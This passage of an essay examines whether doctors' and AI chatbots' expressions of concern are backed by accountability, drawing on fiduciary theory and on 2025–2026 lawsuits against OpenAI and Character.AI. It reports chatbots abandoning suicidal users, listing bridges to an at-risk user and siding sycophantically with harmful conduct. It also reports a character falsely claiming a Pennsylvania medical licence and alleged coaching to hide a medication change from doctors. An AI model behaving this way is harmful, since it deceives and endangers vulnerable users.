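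This is awkward for anyone who thinks accountability is enough, because the harm is a failure to protect. No board would discipline Dr. Lind, since her notes show that she asked the right question and recorded Ruth's answer. A bigger penalty wouldn't help either, because she doesn't know she missed anything.

The evidence is weaker than the argument. The studies are observational, and doctors who respond to hints may also have more time or be better at their jobs in other ways. The studies also measure what doctors show, not what they feel, so a very good actor might get the same results. Halpern cites another finding, from the health researcher Debra Roter, that patients trusted physicians who seemed genuinely worried about them, and that friendliness did not produce this trust. This finding has the same problem, because a physician can seem worried without being worried.

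Halpern doubts that acting could go that far, and describes one of her patients to explain why. A powerful businessman in his late fifties had suddenly become paralysed from the neck down. She approached his bed gently and sorrowfully, which made him feel more ashamed, and he lost interest in talking to her. She came back with the firm tone of a business meeting and asked what he didn't like about talking with her. He yelled at her, she listened calmly, and he began to trust her. She admits that the businesslike tone was an act, but she had no script for being yelled at. She thinks he came to trust her because he could see her following his emotions as they changed, which she believes nobody can do by acting.

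Feeling can also damage care, and the worst case Halpern describes somewhat resembles Dr. Amari's. Ms. G, an artist in her fifties with diabetes, came out of surgery for her second leg amputation to learn that her husband was leaving her for someone else. She refused the dialysis that kept her alive. Her clinicians, including Halpern, all came to share her despair. Within a day they accepted her refusal and turned up the morphine, and she died. They had overlooked that she had felt just as hopeless after the first amputation and recovered, and that her friends were keeping a daily vigil outside her door.

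These doctors had plenty of affective empathy, but none of them asked what else Ms. G might feel the next week. Halpern recommends "engaged curiosity", an interest in the patient's point of view. Feeling supports this interest but doesn't replace it. She also accepts that many visits need much less. Someone with a sore throat may want only a remedy, and a reserved teenager talking about sex or drugs may find an emotionally neutral doctor easier to trust.

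So Halpern values a doctor's feelings mostly because they help the doctor notice what is hidden. When nothing is hidden, or when what is hidden can be found without feeling, Halpern's argument gives Ruth little reason to mind Dr. Lind's coldness.

### Loyal by accident

Suppose Dr. Lind arranges every test, call and referral for Ruth that a devoted doctor would. Galoob and Leib (2018) would say that she may still have failed Ruth. In *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, they argue that fiduciary loyalty, like ordinary loyalty, depends partly on how a person deliberates.

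Galoob and Leib's argument uses a distinction from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person *conforms* to an obligation if her behaviour matches what it requires, and *complies* with it if she also acts for the sake of the obligation. They think that conforming is normally enough to keep a promise. For example, Abner promises to pay Barry five dollars on Tuesday. On Tuesday he hands Barry a five-dollar bill, thinking that it is Wednesday and that the bill is a one. Abner may have behaved badly, but he has kept his promise.

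Galoob and Leib describe a trustee, Tammy, who learns that one of three options would serve her beneficiary, Bernice, and that the other two would set Bernice back badly. Tammy chooses among them by throwing a dart, happens to hit the good one, and carries it out. Bernice gets exactly what a loyal trustee would have given her, yet it seems wrong to call Tammy loyal. Galoob and Leib conclude that loyalty, unlike keeping a promise, can't happen by accident.

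They explain the difference by what shaped the decision. A fiduciary is loyal only if she meets three conditions:

1. The other person's interests matter in her deliberation.
2. They matter because they are that person's interests, and not as a means to something else.
3. She would revise her deliberation if those interests changed.

Tammy fails because she let the dart decide. A double agent who serves one side only to betray it fails the second condition, however helpful he has been so far. None of the conditions requires affection, and Galoob and Leib accept that a disaffected lawyer who is just doing her job can be loyal if she gives her client's interests the right place in her thinking. On this account, Dr. Lind's coldness doesn't make her disloyal, though her reasons for acting as she does might.

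| Why Dr. Lind phones Ruth about the result | Does she do what a careful doctor would do? | Is she loyal by the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine bores her, but she asks what would be best for Ruth | Yes | Yes |
| The board might find out if she didn't | Yes | No, because Ruth's interests matter only as a way to protect the licence |
| She phones whichever name is at the top of the screen | Yes | No, because she would phone even if the call would harm Ruth |

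In practice, the first two rows may be hard to tell apart. Someone might start weighing her patients' interests because she fears the board and, ten years later, do it for the patients' sake without having noticed when she changed.

According to Galoob and Leib, loyalty demands so much because fiduciaries have discretion, and the people who depend on them can't easily monitor how they use it. Ruth therefore has reason to care about what Dr. Lind would do in other circumstances as well as what she does today. A doctor who phones only because of the board has no reason to phone once she is sure the board won't find out, while a doctor who phones for Ruth's sake still has one.

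Other legal scholars treat loyalty as a matter of conduct. Some reduce it to contract, so that a fiduciary owes whatever the two sides agreed to, or would have agreed to if they had thought about it. Matthew Conaglen reduces it to two prohibitions, against acting under a conflict of interest and against profiting from the position. On his view, Dr. Lind is loyal as long as she takes no secret commission from the clinic that does Ruth's scan. Conaglen's view is close to the Australian High Court's in *Breen v. Williams*.

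A conduct rule is easier to apply, because a judge can examine a doctor's bank records but not her reasons. Galoob and Leib rightly reply that the difficulty of proving a state of mind doesn't settle what loyalty is. But their dartboard example is less decisive than they suggest, because a defender of the conduct rule can say that Tammy broke her duty of *care*, not her duty of loyalty, by refusing to use her judgment.

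The choice between these views matters to patients mostly when nobody gets hurt. A doctor who chose Ruth's treatment by throwing a dart and got lucky would owe nothing for malpractice, because malpractice requires damage. If the doctor had also been disloyal, Ruth could in principle claim back the fee, since the usual remedy for disloyalty takes away the fiduciary's gain even if the patient lost nothing.

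Most of what the law demands of doctors isn't about loyalty, though. Fordham Law News' *In Fiduciaries We Trust*, an excerpt from an earlier essay by Galoob and Leib, contrasts fiduciary law with other areas. Someone who refrains from murder only because he fears prison has complied with criminal law. Someone who refrains from injuring his neighbour only because it wouldn't be fun has complied with tort law, which includes malpractice. Negligence law gives Dr. Lind her strongest legal reason to phone Ruth, so even if she calls out of fear, she does nearly everything a court would require of her.

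### If the speaker may have no inner life

These disagreements matter more when an AI system says "I'm worried about you", because the system may have no motives. If loyalty is a rule of conduct, a chatbot's inner life is irrelevant to whether it is loyal. A system that never steered Ruth toward a product for somebody else's profit would comply with Conaglen's two prohibitions, or at least the people running it would.

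Galoob and Leib's conditions are harder to meet, but it isn't obvious that they require consciousness. They concern how a person's interests figure in a decision, which an outsider can partly test. A tester could tell the system that Ruth lives alone, or that she is more afraid of surgery than of dying, and see whether its advice changes as her interests do. The second condition is much harder to test. Ruth's interests might affect the system's output only because satisfied users come back, in which case the system would resemble the double agent. Galoob and Leib wrote about people, and they may have used "deliberation" to mean something only a conscious being can do.

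Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that AI can't replace human empathy in medical and nursing care, however good the technology gets. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* reproduces a later statement from Montemayor's side, which gives as reasons that emotions have biological roots and that simulating them is strategic.

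*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that in therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, a patient must perceive that the person caring for them is genuinely motivated to help because that person feels and thinks that the patient's well-being has value in itself.

This standard is ambiguous. If it depends on what the patient perceives, a sufficiently convincing chatbot could meet it, and so could Dr. Lind on a good day. If it requires the motive to be real, both fail, even though Dr. Lind has a valid licence and an excellent record. The complaint that simulated emotion is strategic also applies to her, and Larson and Yao told doctors that surface acting was sometimes appropriate.

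*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, makes a similar point about definitions. Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and an AI system could plausibly meet that definition. Saying that AI can't be empathic because it can't feel holds it to a stricter standard.

Montemayor and his colleagues could answer that a human doctor who feels nothing today might still come to feel something. Dr. Lind has been ill and frightened herself, and a patient may one day move her. If AI systems can't feel, that will never happen with a chatbot. The difference is real, but it doesn't help Ruth on the day she gets her result.

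*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* adds motivational empathy to the two kinds defined above. This is concern for another person's welfare together with a readiness to act on it. According to the paper, AI is likely to do well at recognising emotions, but current systems lack the other two kinds of empathy. Professional safeguards aim to produce the readiness to act, whether or not the professional feels concern. A company that had to answer for its chatbot might also bring about this readiness.

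In *Computer says "No"*, Curry and Cercas Curry (2022) think that accountability without feeling would leave a problem of judgment. An empathetic reply often tries to change how someone feels, and whether it should depends on the person. A friend might encourage your anger if you have trouble standing up for yourself, and might calm your pride if you tend to be arrogant. They argue that a dialogue system can't understand the emotion well enough to decide, and that nobody can hold it accountable for the consequences. They accept that validating a user's feelings may help in psychotherapy.

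Their two complaints need different remedies. Making somebody liable would address the second but wouldn't by itself improve the system's judgment, just as Dr. Amari's liability doesn't get her through the pile. Experiments are needed to find out whether a system judges emotions badly, and systems have changed a great deal since 2022.

### What the relationship calls for

How much concern a speaker owes also depends on their role. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, imagine a user who tells a chatbot that she is lonely and depressed and has nobody to talk to. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss her personal life and suggests she look for help elsewhere. This might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor or a financial adviser, but it would be a serious failure for a mental health screener in a wellness app, even though the words and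 the inner life behind them are the same.

Hawley's account fits this well, because taking on a role is one way of making a commitment. But Earp and colleagues also think that some roles call for more than helpful acts. In close relationships such as friendship, caring means being motivated by the other person's welfare for its own sake. They assume that present AI systems aren't conscious, and argue that an AI's "care" depends on its programming and often on payment, so it may stop when either changes. They contrast the company that provides the system with parents who hire a nanny. If the parents have to let the nanny go, they still care how the child takes it, and the nanny may too. A company has no such concern for its users unless caring is profitable.

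Payment alone doesn't separate chatbots from doctors, however. Dr. Lind would stop seeing Ruth if Ruth moved to another city, or perhaps if she lost her insurance. Professional care is conditional too, and the rules against abandonment only make it end more slowly. A chatbot looks worse compared with a friend than compared with a doctor.

Earp and colleagues also see a dilemma for anyone who designs an AI friend. If it keeps reminding users that its care depends on programming and a company, they may feel hurt that it doesn't really care. If it doesn't, they may believe it has their interests at heart and tell it things they would otherwise keep to themselves. The doctors face a milder form of this dilemma. Dr. Lind would gain nothing by telling Ruth that she feels nothing, and Ruth loses little by not knowing, because Dr. Lind has a duty to keep what Ruth tells her confidential and to act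 on it.

### Being recognised by another person

Apart from warmth or a phone call from the doctor, a patient may want to be understood. An essay in the technology magazine Stuff (2024) argues that empathy-simulating AI in care and psychotherapy treats a person in need as a mere object, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody really listens. With such AI, nobody who can understand has taken in what the person is going through.

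This seems too strong as a claim about every use. A smoke alarm can't recognise anybody, but a landlord who installs one isn't treating the tenants as objects. The essay does identify a gap in the argument about safeguards, though. When Ruth says "I'm frightened," she may want another person to hear it and see it as a reason to respond.

Dr. Lind can offer recognition in this sense without any warmth, because it depends more on her reasons than on her feelings. If Ruth's interests matter to her because they are Ruth's, she has heard a fact about Ruth that she must answer to, even if she answers stiffly, whereas if she is thinking only of the board, she has heard a possible complaint.

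A penalty can't directly produce concern. Galoob and Leib borrow from philosophy the idea of the wrong kind of reason. A woman's generosity is the right kind of reason to admire her, but an offer of money for admiring her isn't. The threat of losing a licence gives a doctor a reason to phone Ruth, but not a reason to think that she matters. A heavier threat makes the call more likely, but it still isn't a reason to think that she matters. At most, a legal duty can give doctors the training and time in which they might come to think that their patients matter.

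If AI systems have no awareness, as Earp and colleagues assume, then no penalty on anyone could make the system recognise Ruth. A guarantor could still give her someone who must hear her complaint, explain what happened, and perhaps compensate her. She would then be recognised by another person, but only after the conversation in which she said she was frightened.

There is also a case for accepting expressions of concern with no feeling behind them. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, acknowledges serious pitfalls but proposes that AI expressions of empathy could improve people's welfare, partly because AI can simulate empathy without some human biases. Dr. Amari, for example, may feel affection mostly for patients who remind her of her mother. Someone she finds tiresome, who gets neither warmth nor test results from her, might reasonably prefer a machine that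 is patient with everyone, provided that somebody reads the results.

How much Ruth loses without recognition depends on what she came for. The man with the fast breathing needs a doctor at four in the morning, and if one comes, he may not care what anyone thought of him. The client who told his counselor on Thursday that he meant to kill himself may also need someone to care whether he lives. A crisis team can keep him alive through the weekend, but if he believes nobody cares, a counselor who checks on him only to protect her licence may be confirming it.

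## What stands behind an AI system's expressions of concern today?

Suppose the man with the weekend plan had typed his sentence into a chatbot on Thursday night instead of telling his counselor. The reply might well have been the same: "I'm worried about you." After saying this, the counselor had to ask him questions, perhaps phone his wife, and see him again on Monday. What happens after the chatbot's reply depends on the kind of chatbot. He might be using a general assistant such as ChatGPT, a companion app in which he talks to an invented character, or a chatbot his clinic offers patients between appointments.

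In all three, the first protective actions are words. The system can ask whether he is safe tonight, give him the number of a crisis line, urge him to call someone, and refuse to help with the plan. Much of what the counselor did on Thursday was also talk, so this is less of a handicap than it seems. Relying on words also makes the protective action fairly easy to study, since researchers can send a system a message and read the reply.

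### What chatbots do after the kind words

Some of the best-known evidence measures only displayed concern. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues compared 195 replies by physicians on a medical forum with replies from ChatGPT. Health professionals rated 45.1 percent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6 percent of the physicians'. Quartz points out that the chatbot's replies had a median length of 211 words, against 52 for the physicians', and that the chatbot never had to follow up.

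Over 18 months, a Brown University team led by Zainab Iftikhar studied 137 sessions in which language models acted as counselors. In 110 of them, trained peer counselors used the models to counsel themselves. The other 27 were simulated and reviewed by licensed psychologists. The team sorted the ethical failures it found into 15 kinds. One group, which it called deceptive empathy, included phrases like "I hear you". In another, several models withdrew or abruptly ended the conversation when a user mentioned suicidal thoughts, and gave no crisis number. Clinicians called this abandonment, which counselors' code forbids. We can't tell from this list how often a user in danger would encounter such a failure.

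In 2025, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford sent chatbots messages suggesting that the user was thinking about suicide, and Quartz reports that the systems responded appropriately only about 80 percent of the time. One message mentioned a lost job and asked about tall bridges in New York, and a chatbot listed some. If replies were independent, someone who raised the subject on five nights would have about a two in three chance of getting at least one inappropriate answer.

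Agreeableness may be part of the problem. Myra Cheng, also at Stanford, and her colleagues found that 11 leading models sided with users 49 percent more often than people did, even when users described something dishonest or harmful. The counselor protects the man partly by telling him that he is wrong about the weekend, and a system that tends to agree with users will do that badly.

Companies have replaced some of the models behind these findings. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. In response to a lawsuit, the company said that its newer models are better at recognising when somebody needs urgent attention. The most relevant independent checks from 2026 come from journalists, and their results differ by product.

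In June, the news organisation Spotlight PA gave symptoms to chatbots playing doctors and asked for a diagnosis (White, 2026, *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*). Characters on five companion and role-playing sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. In October, Oberoi (2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*) tried and failed to reproduce harmful replies that users of the companion app Character.AI had allegedly received in 2025. The company had added safety measures by then, but one reporter's session would probably miss a failure that occurs once in several hundred conversations.

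So the 80 percent figure probably doesn't describe the newest assistants, but we can't work out the current rate from a company's assurance and two journalists' tests. To find it, someone would have to send the same messages to the new models.

### A general assistant

If ChatGPT gives the man a bad answer, he can identify the company responsible, because OpenAI built, runs and sells the model. But no one at OpenAI has taken him on as a client, and no board can revoke a licence over the conversation.

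His conversation leaves better evidence than a nurse's omission, because a chat produces its own transcript. But someone still has to read it with a complaint in mind. The man may not realise the reply was poor, and if he dies, his family has to find the conversation.

On October 27, 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI over her death in February. According to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine and encouraged her to hide the change from her doctors. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. The parents have not proved their allegations in court. Whatever the verdict, National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk*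 points out that a confident, supportive tone can make unreliable advice seem trustworthy. Displayed concern without backing can therefore leave someone worse off than a curt reply would, if it keeps them from phoning a doctor.

States can sue as well. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the suit accused the company of promoting ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose illness. The sanctions in these cases are damages and court orders, which come after the harm.

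The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could impose requirements in advance. Under federal law, software intended to diagnose or treat a disease can count as a device, and the agency doesn't have to accept a company's description of its product's purpose. Chris Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, told Law360 that the FDA's decision not to treat chatbots as devices lets companies evade their legal responsibilities. The law firm Cooley (2026) attributes the lack of enforcement to timing and limited resources, and warns companies not to treat it as a settled position.

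The condition a general assistant meets least well is the power to act. It usually doesn't know the man's address or his wife's phone number, and it can do little if he closes the app and doesn't return. OpenAI could give it more power. Whether the law requires a company to alert anyone outside the conversation is a separate question.

### A chatbot inside a clinic

If the man's own clinic runs the chatbot, he has a file, a counselor and an appointment on Monday. A clinic that courts can hold liable and a licensed counselor stand behind the chatbot's "I'm worried about you." Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that states are willing to let AI support care, and sometimes deliver it, but expect licensed humans to remain accountable for it. The clinic would also struggle to pass the conversation off as entertainment. Jordan Cohen, a health care lawyer quoted in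 TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI*, thinks a health care provider may have a harder time arguing that its chatbot wasn't giving medical advice.

If the clinic has set it up to, the chatbot here could book him an urgent appointment or page whoever is on call. If it only adds a flag to a list, his safety depends on who reads the list and when. In Dr. Amari's practice, the flag might wait six weeks, as test results do.

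Discovery is more likely with a clinic's chatbot than with a general assistant, because the counselor may see the transcript, and a colleague or a lawyer can compare it with what she did next. But the chatbot's backing comes from the clinic and can't exceed the clinic's own, so all the weaknesses of professional safeguards carry over.

Regulators are still working out how to oversee AI in health care. In May 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards announced a group to draft model guidelines on AI tools in medical practice. Utah has agreed to give ElizaChat, a mental health chat app, regulatory flexibility in exchange for operating on agreed terms.

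### A companion app

On a companion app, the man might be talking to a character that another user wrote. Character.AI, which has more than 20 million monthly users, hosts over 18 million such characters. Its owner, Character Technologies, is easy to identify and sue, but when a character causes harm, the company can point to the user who created it and to the notice that the character is fictional.

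A user who notices a failure can complain, but the obvious place to do so is the company itself, whereas a complaint about a nurse can go to a licensing board that doesn't work for the nurse. In October 2026 Kentucky's attorney general released the full text of a lawsuit he had filed against Character Technologies in January. According to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"*, the lawsuit cites a March 2025 email to the company's help center, in which a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, written "Bro I don't care", and urged the user to commit suicide.

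Sanctions seem to have some effect. Holland & Knight reports that families in four states settled five lawsuits against a chatbot company in January 2026 over alleged suicides and mental health crises among minors. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* notes that the company had barred minors from its chatbots the previous autumn. Public worry was growing at the same time, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the ban.

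In October 2026 Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company kept operating while it looked for a buyer, and expected a sale by late November or early December. RTTNews' *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million and said the company might wind the platform down if no sale went through.

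A company cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are worth $75 million, a $200 million judgment threatens it no more than a $75 million one, and anyone who wins at trial would compete with its other creditors for that money. A counselor who closes her practice has to help her clients find someone else, whereas Character.AI told subscribers that it intended to give them advance notice of changes affecting paid features.

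The bankruptcy also affects confidentiality. Novakovic (2025), in *Does your therapy bot really care about you?*, contrasts psychologists, who owe their patients a fiduciary duty, with therapy apps that can use what people confide to target them with ads. CBS News reports that Character.AI's privacy policy allows the company to disclose chat transcripts in connection with a sale. State attorneys general intervened in the bankruptcy over this. WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported 24 states in mid-October, and Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) later reported 40 attorneys general.

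| | Who must answer | How a failure comes to light | What they can lose | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | The company | Transcripts, if a user, family or tester complains | Damages, court orders | Talk, and point to help |
| Clinic's chatbot | The clinic and its licensed staff | Staff review, the patient's file, complaints to a board | Licences, damages (often insured) | Whatever the clinic has connected it to |
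| Companion app | The company, which may blame a character's creator | Complaints to the company, investigators, lawsuits | Damages and court orders, up to what the company owns | Talk, in character |

### "Emilie"

Pennsylvania has tested whether a state's medical licensing law can apply to a chatbot. In February 2026 the state set up a 12-member task force on AI systems that practise a profession without a licence, along with a complaint form, a hotline and an email address. An investigator from the state's professional licensing department then opened a free Character.AI account and searched for "psychiatry". He chose a character called Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

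The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) gives the state's account of an investigator's conversation with Emilie, an AI character. The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she could assess if medication might help, she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." She claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, she said that she was licensed there too and had once done "a stint in Philadelphia". She then gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not valid for practising medicine in Pennsylvania. By April 17, 2026, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

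The state's medical board sued Character Technologies in the Commonwealth Court on May 1 under the Medical Practice Act, rather than a law about AI. The act forbids anyone without a licence to practise medicine or to claim to be authorised to practise it, for example by using a title. The state argues that the company itself practises medicine unlawfully by letting a character pose as a licensed doctor. It asked the court to order the company to stop, including through a preliminary injunction that would apply while the case continues.

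Character Technologies replies that users create the characters for entertainment and role-playing, and that notices in every chat warn people that the characters aren't real and shouldn't be relied on for professional advice. According to the law firm Dechert, the company also argues that a user who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

The argument about reliance would be strong against someone suing for compensation but is weaker against a licensing board, because under the Act the state need not show "that any person is individually injured". The board can stop an unlicensed surgeon before he operates on anybody. But it has to persuade the court that the company, and not just the user who wrote Emilie, held her out as a doctor. Cohen expects the company to cite Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from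 liability for what their users post. He thinks courts may hesitate to extend that protection to a company that tunes the model and limits its output.

In a different case, a Florida mother sued Character Technologies after her teenage son's suicide, and the company raised another defence, that the First Amendment barred the claim. At an early stage, the judge refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE. The parties later settled, so no appeal court examined the point.

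The Pennsylvania case was still pending on August 18, when Nath, Quinn and Humphries (2026) wrote about it in *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*, and reports on the bankruptcy in October mention no ruling. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the board may be able to continue its case. If it wins, the company will have to stop its characters from posing as doctors, but users will receive no money because the board didn't ask for any.

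### A guarantor who does not exist

Suppose the man with the weekend plan finds Emilie on Thursday night and warily asks whether she is a real psychiatrist with a licence in his state. He wants to know whether she understands depression, but also whether somebody has checked her training and whether she has something to lose if she lets him down.

Given the false licence number, he may reasonably stop worrying about both questions. He might also stop looking for a psychiatrist, because he thinks he has found one who has offered to assess him, but no assessment will take place. If he complains to the medical board, it will find no such licence, and his family will have no doctor to sue for malpractice. In the nurse's calculation, the character's loss from doing nothing is zero because it has no licence to suspend. He could still pursue the company, but it will respond that he was reading fiction.

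He could have checked the number, but most adults in the 2018 poll didn't know how to look up a doctor's disciplinary record. Labeling a chatbot's text as a physician's was also enough to make readers in Ruben's experiment trust it more.

The company has a point about many of its users. Some of Emilie's 45,500 interactions must have come from people who wanted to play a scene with a psychiatrist. On some of the sites, Spotlight PA's reporter had to create the doctor, and a user who invents the doctor himself isn't being deceived. White describes a Replika character that at first said it couldn't give advice and recommended a health care provider. The character gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor, and it added, "Let's focus on getting you feeling better, shall we?"

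The investigator's situation was different. He hadn't written Emilie. He found her by searching for a medical specialty, reported symptoms, and asked directly about her licence. Viewers can't ask a television doctor that question. An app could let its characters play doctors but have them break character when a user asks about credentials, which would spoil little of the fun. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini claimed no licence in the same reporter's test, so the problem seems to lie more in how companies design their products than in what the technology can do.

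### Laws against borrowed titles

The American Psychological Association had complained about this kind of misrepresentation before Pennsylvania sued. In 2025 it asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate chatbots that market themselves as therapists. Vaile Wright, the association's senior director of health care innovation, objected to the implication that "there's a level of expertise that isn't really there," Quartz reports. In November 2025 the association's experts added that there was no solid evidence that any chatbot or wellness app could do the job of a trained mental health professional. The complaints about misrepresentation and ability are separate, because a chatbot that gave excellent advice would still mislead people if it claimed a licence.

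Several states have since written the rule into law. California's AB 489 regulates chatbots that impersonate licensed health professionals or otherwise mislead people about clinical credentials, according to National Law Review's *'Emilie' Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026). Since January 1, 2026, Oregon has forbidden any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, to use a professional nursing title. Delaware's version also covers doctors. Seven states go further and ban AI therapy chatbots altogether, according to Ruder's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026).

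Banning chatbots from using professional titles removes a false reason for relying on them. Under such a law, Emilie could still tell the man it was worried about him, and nobody would be there to see him on Monday. But he would be more likely to realize this in time to call someone else.

Disclaimers are a harder problem for lawmakers because they are often true. A notice that a character isn't a real person corrects the false belief that it holds a licence, if the user reads the notice and remembers it during the conversation. Companies also use such notices to argue that they owe the user nothing. Cooley warns that this can backfire, since a regulator may treat a disclaimer as evidence that the company knew the law.

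New York's Senate passed a bill on May 26, 2026, S7263A, that would take away this defence, so a company could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. Companies would face penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Dechert, writing while the bill awaited action in the state Assembly, notes that the amended version no longer lets individuals sue. If it becomes law in that form, the man or his family would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

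## Must an AI company act when a user appears to be in danger?

Most American states have some version of the *Tarasoff* duty to protect people whom a patient threatens, but so far no court appears to have imposed it on an AI company. The duty rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, believes that a chatbot has no such relationship with its user under current law (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). If he is right, a company that reads a threat is in much the same position as the campus police in *Tarasoff*, who had no duty to warn the victim.

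Families from a small Canadian town are asking a federal court in California to decide otherwise.

### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Employees then read her conversations to decide whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not tell them. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, confirmed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

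The employees' recommendation is in dispute. The families allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and advised alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders overruled them. Later complaints allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations under Chris Lehane, made that decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon also said that public relations played no part. In the passages Bond quotes, he doesn't say whether the investigators had advised a referral. If they had, the case would resemble *Tarasoff*, where a superior called off steps that a worried therapist had started.

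Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public.

On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

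Canadian ministers called in OpenAI's executives two weeks later. Within days, O'Leary wrote in a letter that the company would refer the same account to the police under its newer rules. In March, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, also asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter apologising to the town for not alerting the police.

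Days after the apology, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Later that month, the province filed its own suit in California, accusing the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product. The province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

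### "Not a therapist"

In November, OpenAI asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss these suits, which by then numbered 41. One plaintiff, a victim's husband, had argued that the company owed the duty to protect. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They also argued that the First Amendment protects the conversations, and that the law on defective products does not apply because ChatGPT is an online service, not a product.

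The first argument succeeded in the Grace Community Church case, where California's highest court excused the pastors partly because they were not licensed therapists. But such a rule exempts unqualified helpers from the duty, however many people confide in them. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told Kitson that therapists are trained to assess threats and bound by strict legal standards, and that AI companies lack both the expertise and the accountability. That is a good reason not to rely on a company's judgment about who is dangerous, but a weaker reason to excuse carelessness by a company that employs people to make that judgment.

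Even if Corley treated OpenAI like a therapist, the families might lose. California's statute requires a threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, and OpenAI says that none of the more than 10,000 messages on the account mentioned the school. The families would also have to show that a call to the RCMP in June would have prevented the shooting the next February. The province says it would have, but it is hard to prove what the police would have done.

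OpenAI also wants to move the case to British Columbia, and Corley scheduled a hearing on this for December 17. Canadian courts have been clearer about when a clinician *may* break confidentiality than about when she must. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose what a man had told him. The court listed three factors, which are similar to OpenAI's threshold: a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, serious harm, and imminent danger.

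As of early December 2026, Corley had not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. Her reported ruling that month was about how much of the conversations the public may read.

### When the user is the one in danger

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that summer. Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI* calls theirs the first known wrongful death suit against an AI company. In their complaint, they allege that ChatGPT knew of four earlier attempts and that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

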